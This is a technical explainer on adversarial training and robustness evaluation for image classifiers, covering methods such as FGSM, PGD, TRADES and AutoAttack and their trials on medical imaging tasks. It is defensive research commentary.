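In the four-pixel classifier described earlier, FGSM lowered the ill patient's total s from 0.4 to −0.4. One training update on the perturbed image, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes the weights from 2, −3, 1 and −2 to about 2.15, −2.85, 1.12 and −1.88, and raises the constant from 0.5 to 0.80. A new FGSM attack on the original image lowers s only to 0.14, so the classifier still diagnoses the patient correctly, giving illness a probability of 54%.

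The absolute weights still add up to 8, so the attack still shifts s by 0.8. More than half of the improvement came from the larger constant, which makes every patient look more ill, and training on healthy patients in later batches would bring the constant back down. Over many batches, training has to shrink the weights on pixels that help the attacker more than they help the diagnosis.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD, although they were accurate after ordinary training. Rodriguez and colleagues advised hospitals that cannot defend a model to choose the smallest adequate network, but this advice may be wrong for a team that trains adversarially.

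### Mixed batches and the TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, mixed clean and attacked images when they trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. In a batch of m images they replaced k with attacked versions and used the loss

(sum of clean losses + λ · sum of attacked losses) / (m − k + λk)

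They set m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, which gives the attacked images about 23% of the total weight. They also drew a new ε for each image, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that value. Mixing clean and attacked images in each batch mattered partly because batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch. Some later designs keep separate averages for clean and attacked images.

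Neither method directly asks for the same prediction before and after the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, do so with a loss called TRADES. They start by splitting the error under the worst possible attack into two parts:

error under attack = clean error + share of images classified correctly but within reach of a wrong answer

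In terms of clean accuracy A and adversarial success rate S, the last part is A × S. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x))

Here p(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the loss in this form. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ instead of β and allow the order of the two predictions to be reversed.

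The two losses can rank classifiers differently. For example, an attack might lower the probability of the correct diagnosis from 90% to 60% for one classifier and from 55% to 50% for another.

| Probability of the correct diagnosis | Loss on the attacked image | Clean loss | KL divergence | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 60% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.311 | 1.97 |
| 55%, then 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.63 |

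Training on attacked images favours the classifier that remains more confident in the right answer, while TRADES favours the one whose prediction barely changes. The second TRADES term doesn't use the correct diagnosis, so developers can add unlabelled images to that term, but it also doesn't penalise a stable wrong prediction.

A large β in TRADES can lower clean accuracy too much. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, two classes alternate in bands so narrow that every point is within ε of the other class. A perfect classifier has 0% error on clean data and 100% under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both, and TRADES approaches that classifier as β grows. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

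TRADES uses PGD for the inner maximisation, but PGD can't start from the clean image because the divergence there is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The algorithm therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise to the image first.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images could be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. They compared it with a network trained and tested with a different one-step attack, which moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely and so never uses the correct label. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with ε in grey levels.

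| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with the correct label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack should not improve accuracy, and Kurakin and colleagues attribute the 12-point gain to what they call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step is so predictable that the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation. Ordinary patient images lack this clue, as do images perturbed by a different method.

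Leaking can also go unnoticed. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained adversarially, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. The attack caused many more errors than that, so overall accuracy still fell, which hid the leak.

FGSM is not a sufficient test, even when it uses the predicted label instead of the correct one to remove the leak. The Inception network trained on steps towards the least likely class had 73.9% accuracy under that attack at ε = 16. An iterative version reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, barely better than the 0.7% of a network with no adversarial training.

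### Gradient masking

One-step training can reach a low training loss in two ways. The network can become robust to every perturbation within the budget, or its loss surface can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there no longer points towards a harmful perturbation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the second had happened to Kurakin and colleagues' network. They measured its errors, and those of a conventionally trained copy, at ε = 16/256 on a 0 to 1 scale.

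| Attack | Error, conventional training | Error, one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Assuming the attacks corrected no errors, the white-box success rate against the adversarially trained network was about 6%, which looks like strong protection. The transferred attack had a success rate of about 18%, although its attacker knew less about the network. Adding a random half-step before the gradient step raised the white-box rate to 55%, even though the random step uses no information about the network and needs no extra gradient computation. This attack also did more damage than one with two gradient steps, so for this network a random first step worked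 better than a step along the gradient at the original image.

The problem was the gradient's direction. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the conventional network, so a check for vanishing gradients would not have found the problem.

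Tramèr and colleagues address this problem by computing some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained can't lower its loss by degrading its own gradients. This reduced the worst error under transfer attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the networks remained vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also appear suddenly, after FGSM training has worked for many epochs (passes through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it in an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. At around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

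They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before the collapse, the loss was almost linear within the budget, so FGSM found nearly the worst perturbation and the network learned from it. Afterwards, the FGSM images were easy to classify, so training on them no longer improved the network.

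On a collapsed network, Wong and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations tended to lie between the original pixel values and the limits of the budget, a region that FGSM skips. The made-up margin in the previous section follows the same pattern, with a correct diagnosis at a step of 0 or 8 grey levels and a wrong one at 2 or 4.

The failure can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained at ε = 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find such a filter in deep networks.

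Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted pattern, with the FGSM perturbation as the pattern. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drifting weights. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a network forgets nearly all the features that several classes share when catastrophic overfitting occurs. It also distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy when adversarial training continues for too long.

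### Random starts, smaller steps and other remedies

Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
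| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The two collapsed networks have the highest accuracy on clean images, so a developer who tested only clean and FGSM images would probably choose one of them. Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their conclusion matches the older PGD results they cite, but their own PGD network was 4.6 points more accurate under attack than their random-start FGSM network.

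FGSM training with a random start can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues tested this on a small digit classifier using exact verification, which proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. At ε = 0.1, 96.8% of test images were verified as robust after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that change every pixel by exactly ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not the key. Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average perturbation smaller, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. With a step of 1.25ε, the typical change per pixel is

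ε · √(−1.25³/6 + 1.25²/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.89ε

or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did indeed do as well as the random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%.

A smaller step only moves the problem to a larger ε. In those experiments, the random start extended the working range of FGSM training from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Early stopping is a fallback. After each epoch, a developer can run five steps of PGD on one batch of training images and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. This check takes little compute, but in the table early stopping lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

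Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + random noise)

The penalty keeps the loss close to linear around each image, as FGSM requires. GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255 and over 200 epochs. But it takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, roughly as long as PGD training with five steps, so it loses much of the time saved by using one step.

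Recent methods try to prevent collapse without that extra computation. *SORA* (2026) describes a 2025 method that sets each image's step size according to how closely the starting noise matches the gradient's direction. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the perturbation back to the budget. Other methods start from perturbations saved from earlier in training, or from a universal pattern that works on many images. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) warns that many of the fast methods can still collapse, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls PGD training the de facto standard.

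Collapse also depends on the data and the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Many attacks on medical images use budgets of 1/255 or 2/255. FGSM training may be safe at these budgets, but each trained network needs a PGD test to confirm it.

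### What a sound test needs

A test of an adversarially trained classifier should begin with PGD, using many steps and several random starts, because the measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with PGD at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts, so its error rate more than doubled between the weakest attack and the strongest.

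AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four. If two attacks each cause errors on a different 40% of images, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 20% when they are combined. The settings are fixed, so a developer can't weaken the test by accident. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that requires at least three classes, so testing a two-class diagnosis needs a modified set of attacks.

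Transfer attacks help check for gradient masking because they compute the gradient on another network. A test should include perturbations from a conventionally trained network and from a separately trained copy of the defended one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 86.0% accurate against PGD images from a conventionally trained copy, 64.2% against those from an adversarially trained copy, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack. Accuracy should fall in this order when the defended network's gradients are useful.

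Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Transfer attacks, or attacks without gradients, succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
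- A much larger ε does not raise the success rate.

A badly tuned attack also produces some of these signs. Undefended medical classifiers showed the last sign when FGSM overshot. In either case, the robust accuracy is too high to trust. A defence that shows none of the signs may still be unsound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and warn, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, that the five signs don't cover all cases.

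Finally, the attack must be adapted to the defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. By adapting their attacks, they broke six of these completely and one partially. If a defence cleaned the image with a step that has no usable gradient, they ran that step normally but skipped it when computing the gradient. If a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training was one of the two defences without masked gradients, and its accuracy under attack was still 47% at ε = 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale.

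## Trials of adversarial training on medical images

Adversarial training keeps medical image classifiers' predictions stable under perturbations of about the same size and kind as those used in training. Most of the trained classifiers still misclassify images with larger or different perturbations, and some that seemed robust fail under an attack stronger than FGSM.

### Kidney and stomach cancer slides

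Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained networks to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer on tissue slides from 897 patients in a public archive, then tested them on 249 patients from a different hospital, in Aachen. They cut each slide into tiles, labelled each tile with its patient's diagnosis, and averaged the predictions over 100 random tiles per slide. For adversarial training, they attacked the training tiles with PGD at ε = 0.0015, the largest of their three main test budgets.

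The table shows the attacks' flip rates against the ResNet-50 on 450 tiles.

| ε | FGSM, conventional training | FGSM, after PGD training | AutoAttack, conventional training | AutoAttack, after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 13.33% | 0.70% | 13.56% | 0.70% |
| 0.00075 | 32.67% | 2.89% | 33.11% | 2.89% |
| 0.0015 | 46.00% | 6.44% | 48.67% | 6.89% |
| 0.1 | 64.22% | 62.00% | 54.89% | 62.00% |

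At the three small budgets, training cut the flip rate by a factor of at least 7. FGSM and AutoAttack give similar results on the trained network, so there is little sign of gradient masking. At ε = 0.1, about 25 grey levels, training gave no protection. The team tested nothing between 0.0015 and 0.1, so the trial doesn't show where the protection ends. Most other medical experiments use budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, which lie in that gap.

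The same pattern appears in the patient-level AUC under PGD. The team repeated the experiment on two subtypes of stomach cancer, with 191 training patients and a test group from Bern.

| ε | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, ResNet after PGD training | Stomach, ResNet | Stomach, ResNet after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.380 | 0.731 |
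| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.029 | 0.679 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.932 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

On kidney slides, adversarial training raised AUC under the strongest of these attacks from 0.429 to 0.932. On stomach slides, the adversarially trained network still lost more than half of its advantage over guessing under attack. The stomach task was harder even without an attack and had about a fifth as many training patients. Part of the contrast between 0.429 and 0.000 comes from the number of classes, because an attack that succeeds on every image guarantees an AUC of 0 only when there are two classes.

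### The vision transformer and a larger convolutional network

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that pathology products should use vision transformers, which they describe as inherently robust. Under the strongest PGD attack on kidney slides, their transformer had an AUC of 0.827 without any defence, compared with 0.429 for the ResNet. Adversarial training raised the ResNet's AUC to 0.932, a larger gain than switching to the undefended transformer would have given. Training also raised the transformer's AUC to 0.906 under the strongest attack, but lowered it slightly under the weakest, from 0.944 to 0.932.

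The third network, BiT, is a convolutional network like ResNet but with more parameters and more pretraining. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated the benefit of adversarial training. Training cut BiT's flip rate from 46.0% to 23.3% under FGSM at ε = 0.0015, but only from 56.9% to 41.6% under AutoAttack.

Even these figures make BiT look better protected than it was. At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack and Square Attack flipped exactly the same share of tiles for each conventionally trained network (54.89% for ResNet, 58.00% for BiT and 55.78% for the transformer). Both attacks normally skip images the classifier already misclassifies, so they probably flipped every tile the networks had classified correctly, in which case these percentages are the networks' accuracies on single tiles. Dividing the AutoAttack flip rates by these accuracies gives approximate adversarial success rates.

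| Network | Success rate of AutoAttack at ε = 0.0015, conventional training | After PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89% | 11% |
| BiT | 98% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 24% | 7% |

The right-hand column uses the same calculation for the trained networks. By this estimate, adversarial training gave BiT almost no protection at the perturbation budget used in training, but it worked well for the other two networks.

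The team also tried AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. At its strongest setting, it flipped 55.8% of the conventional ResNet's predictions and 75.8% of the adversarially trained ResNet's. Adversarial training also raised the transformer's rate, from 45.1% to 64.4%. Only BiT became more robust, with its rate falling from 70.0% to 51.6%. The team therefore warns that the defence requires knowing in advance which type of attack the classifier will face.

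### What a test with FGSM alone can show

In *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, Yenumala, Zhang and Lo retrained three networks, pretrained on photographs, on four MedMNIST collections, with the images enlarged from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels. They then trained the networks further on FGSM images with ε = 0.001 and tested them on FGSM images with ε from 0.001 to 0.005, which changes each pixel by at most 1.3 grey levels.

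Accuracy under FGSM rose in every reported case. On retinal OCT scans at ε = 0.005, for example, a DenseNet121's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 58.1%. Some of the other results look too good, because the attack had almost no effect at any ε. One of these came from knowledge distillation, a different defence that trains a small network to copy a larger network's probabilities.

| Images and defended network | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.001 | FGSM, ε = 0.005 | Share of the largest class |
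|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, MobileNetV2 | 71.79% | 73.08% | 74.36% | 73.1% |
| Skin, MobileNetV2 | 65.54% | 67.03% | 66.33% | 66.9% |
| Skin, distilled network | 68.98% | 68.98% | 68.73% | 66.9% |

A program that gave every image the most common diagnosis would be about as accurate as these three networks, and no attack could change its answers. The networks may have behaved this way, but their accuracies alone aren't enough to tell. Their sensitivity for the rarer diagnoses would show whether they did.

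If FGSM still fools a trained classifier, the defence has failed. If it doesn't, an FGSM-only test cannot show whether the classifier is robust or its gradients have become useless to a one-step attack, as in catastrophic overfitting. Distillation results need particular caution, because Carlini and Wagner developed their attack in 2017 to break a defence based on distillation.

Defences often prove less effective when tested with stronger attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. Adversarial training can still provide some robustness. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports that adversarially trained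 models kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74% on five MedMNIST collections under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, three times Yenumala and colleagues' largest budget. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% or less.

### Five networks on skin cancer images

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, ran FGSM and stronger attacks on the same trained networks, which shows what an FGSM test can miss. They trained five networks on 2,637 images to separate malignant from benign skin lesions and tested them on 660. Adversarial training used 10-step PGD at ε = 2/255, while the test attacks used ε = 4/255. The strongest test combined two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table gives accuracy after adversarial training.

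| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack (two attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |

ConvNeXt and EfficientNet-B2 differ by less than half a point under FGSM but by 66 points under AutoAttack. A developer choosing by FGSM accuracy would have picked DenseNet121, which misdiagnosed more than half of all images under AutoAttack.

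Three of the networks were 15 to 34 points more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this pattern to label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct label. These networks seem to have learned to classify images more accurately from the perturbations than from the skin lesions. ResNet-50 was also more accurate under PGD than without an attack, so leaking may affect multi-step attacks too.

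Adversarial training clearly worked only for ConvNeXt. Assuming the attack corrected no errors, its success rate against ConvNeXt fell from 85% before adversarial training to 10% after it. Neethunath and colleagues credit ConvNeXt's large filters and transformer-like design, and suggest that MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 are fragile because they use depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. But ConvNeXt also uses depthwise convolutions. Another possible explanation is that ConvNeXt, unlike the other four networks, has no batch normalisation. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found that the best results in adversarial training required separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images. Both explanations remain uncertain because Neethunath and colleagues trained each network only once.

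### Retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays

Dong, Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training under the same attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them at four values of ε. Besides PGD training and TRADES, they tried MART, HAT and MPAdvT. MART gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. HAT adds training images with larger perturbations to limit the loss of clean accuracy. MPAdvT trains on several kinds of perturbation and was designed for medical images. The table shows accuracy on the two-class retinal task. AutoAttack never turns a misclassified image into a correctly classified one, so the success rate can be calculated from these accuracies.

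| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| PGD | 58.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 28% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 25.4% | 59% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 49.2% | 11% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 68% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 28% |

All five methods of adversarial training kept the success rate below 10% at 1/255, compared with 82% for the conventionally trained network. MART had the lowest success rate at 8/255, but its network classified only 55% of unaltered images correctly in a two-class task, so the low success rate has little practical value.

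The best method also depends on the perturbation size. On the two-class skin task, HAT had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 (63.2%, against 57.9% for PGD training), but at 8/255 its accuracy was 22.3%, against 34.8% for PGD training. HAT led at 1/255 because it was more accurate on unaltered images (68.6% against 61.2%), even though AutoAttack fooled it on a slightly larger share of the images it had classified correctly (8% against 5%). A developer who tested only at the usual 8/255 would reject the HAT network, although it would diagnose more images correctly if attackers changed each pixel by no more than one or two grey levels.

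Larger networks gained more from adversarial training. After PGD training on the four-class retinal task, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 41.5% for a Wide-ResNet, 28.3% for ResNet-18 and 24.2% for MobileNetV2. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs sufficient network capacity. MobileNetV2 also did badly in Neethunath and colleagues' comparison.

HAT's results on that task are harder to explain. It had the highest accuracy of any method on the Wide-ResNet (43.9%) and MobileNetV2 (27.5%), but the lowest on ResNet-18 (1.7%). Either its performance depends heavily on the network or one of the training runs went wrong. Differences of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence without repeated runs.

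For chest X-rays, the team measured AUC across 14 diseases under 20-step PGD.

| ε | Conventional training | PGD training at 8/255 | PGD training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 0.157 | 0.626 | 0.602 |
| 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.531 | 0.517 |
| 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.355 | 0.304 |

Without an attack, all three networks had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.74. The adversarially trained networks kept most of their ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones under perturbations of 1/255, but almost none of it at 4/255. At 8/255, they ranked healthy patients above ill ones more often than not, although one of them had been trained on perturbations of that size.

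### Cancer on CT, mammograms and MRI

Another group trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, to recognise cancer in lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. As a defence, they attacked half the images in every training batch with PGD. They tested with FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD. The largest gains on attacked images were as follows.

| Images | Accuracy, no attack | Largest loss under PGD, conventional training | Largest gain from adversarial training |
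|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 49.8 points | 42.9 points |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 52.9 points | 35.7 points |
| MRI | 93.6% | 87.3 points | 73.2 points |

The gains shrank as the perturbation budget used in testing grew. Training with a very small budget added little robustness, while training with too large a budget stopped the network from learning, so it did badly on both clean and attacked images.

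The researchers also used PGD attacks to identify images the conventional network was more likely to misclassify. For each test image, they measured the smallest ε at which PGD changed the network's prediction, then set aside the 20% of images that flipped at the smallest ε. Accuracy on the remaining images was higher by 5.9 points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI, which implies accuracy of about 52%, 62% and 73% on the images set aside. On CT, the network did little better than guessing on those images, so sending them to a radiologist would not reduce machine accuracy.

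A hospital could measure the flip point for new patients, since this doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis, but it would have to attack every image at several perturbation budgets. Sending the least confident predictions to a radiologist would be simpler and might pick out many of the same images, since a less confident prediction usually lies closer to the decision threshold.

### Mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound

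Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, wanted a classifier that resists attacks and also copes with changes in image contrast, as between scanners. Their method, RTDA, applies cross-entropy to the attacked image and adds a penalty when the predictions for the clean, attacked and artificially altered versions differ:

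loss = cross-entropy(attacked image) + λ · disagreement(clean, altered, attacked)

Five models for each method were trained against 7-step PGD and tested against 20-step PGD. On chest X-rays, ordinary adversarial training beat RTDA by 3 to 5 points at the larger perturbation budgets. Ordinary adversarial training was also more robust on lung ultrasound, though RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy at the largest budget, where an earlier method of the same kind fell to around 30%.

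The results differed on mammograms, where RTDA was the most robust method at budgets up to 8 and ordinary adversarial training was rarely more than 5 points better than no defence. The team suggests that images of 1024 × 1024 pixels are harder to attack. A simpler explanation is that the training attack barely altered the images, since its budget was 0.15 for mammograms, compared with 2 for X-rays. Test budgets went up to 8, so these numbers can't be per-pixel limits on a 0 to 1 scale and must be grey levels or, more probably, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Either way, the training attack changed a typical mammogram pixel by less than a fifth of a grey level.

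### A CT quality checker

A model observer is a program that judges image quality in place of a human reader, so that a hospital can find the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable scans. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked one that looks for small cylinders in scans of a plastic test object. The network outputs a confidence score from 0 to 3 for the presence of a cylinder and marks its position. The team trained five models on different splits of 30,000 images.

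FGSM changed up to about 75% of the confidence ratings at intermediate perturbation budgets (ε). The team then retrained the network, generating new attacked images throughout training and giving them half the weight in the rating loss. FGSM then had almost no success at ε up to about 0.01, but still succeeded about 60% of the time near ε = 0.1. Training against attacks on the rating also made the marked position more stable, probably because both tasks share the network's early layers. Retraining did not significantly change performance on unaltered scans, measured with a version of AUC that also requires the correct position.

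The team's stronger test was the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose success rate on the ratings fell from 52% to 7%. The 52% is suspiciously low, because this version of the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, with no upper limit on its size, and should succeed nearly every time against an undefended network. It did worse than single-step FGSM, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of uninformative gradients. The cause may be the way Balli and colleagues converted the network's single confidence score into four artificial class scores for the attack. If so, the 7% is weak evidence of how well a better-adapted attack could do.

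### Universal perturbations

Adversarial training on medical images has had its weakest results against universal perturbations, which use one fixed pattern for every image. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto retrained Inception V3 classifiers in five rounds. In each round they computed ten universal patterns, added a randomly chosen one to half of the training images, and trained for five more epochs. They then computed a new pattern against the retrained network and measured its flip rate.

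| Images | Flip rate before retraining | After five rounds | Typical change per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 82.1% | 6.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% | 5.4 |
| Retinal OCT | 70.2% | 13.1% | 3.0 |

Half of the X-ray test images showed pneumonia, and after retraining the new pattern made the network call most images normal. A flip rate near 50% therefore means the attack hid most of the pneumonia cases. Even on OCT scans, where the flip rate fell furthest, the attack changed the diagnosis of about 40% of the normal scans to diabetic macular edema.

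The retraining method probably explains much of the weakness. A network that sees only ten patterns per round can learn to ignore those ten, and the attacker then computes another. In preliminary experiments, Balli and colleagues likewise found that retraining on images attacked using the previous version of the network brought no gain. PGD training avoids this problem by computing a new perturbation for every image against the current network.

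The size of the patterns may also matter. The last column of the table shows each pattern's root-mean-square change, calculated from the pattern sizes and average image brightness that Hirano and colleagues give. Retraining helped most where the pattern was faintest. All three patterns were at least seven times as large as the biggest perturbation in the pathology team's successful training.

Retraining worked better when the attacker wanted one particular diagnosis. On OCT scans and X-rays, the targeted success rate fell from about 95% to the rate expected without any attack. On skin images it fell to about 30%, against a baseline of about 10%, and the pattern still made the classifier label 30% of benign moles as melanomas. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* reports a better result for untargeted patterns on X-rays, with a flip rate of 22.1% after the same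 kind of retraining, so this method doesn't give poor results for every classifier.

### Larger and pretrained models

Recent trials have moved from single-purpose classifiers to large pretrained models. Dong, Chen and colleagues took a CLIP model pretrained on radiology images, fine-tuned it adversarially on one collection of chest X-rays, and tested it on three others without further training. The best of three fine-tuning methods, FARE, gave these AUCs:

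| Test collection | No attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.866 | 0.694 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.702 | 0.541 |
| PadChest | 0.627 | 0.505 |

The team's conclusion that robustness carries over effectively to new datasets seems fair for CheXpert. But on PadChest, which covers 192 conditions, many of them rare, the attacked model ranked patients no better than chance. The comparison also lacks the same model without adversarial fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining performance is due to that training.

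*SafeMed-R1* uses reinforcement learning to extend adversarial training to models that answer questions about medical images. The resulting models kept high accuracy under PGD attacks that caused models with standard fine-tuning to fail. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were more robust than models that answer directly. Reasoning may improve robustness, or the attack may have been weaker because it is harder to compute a useful gradient through a long written argument. A transfer attack from the model that answers directly would help distinguish these explanations.

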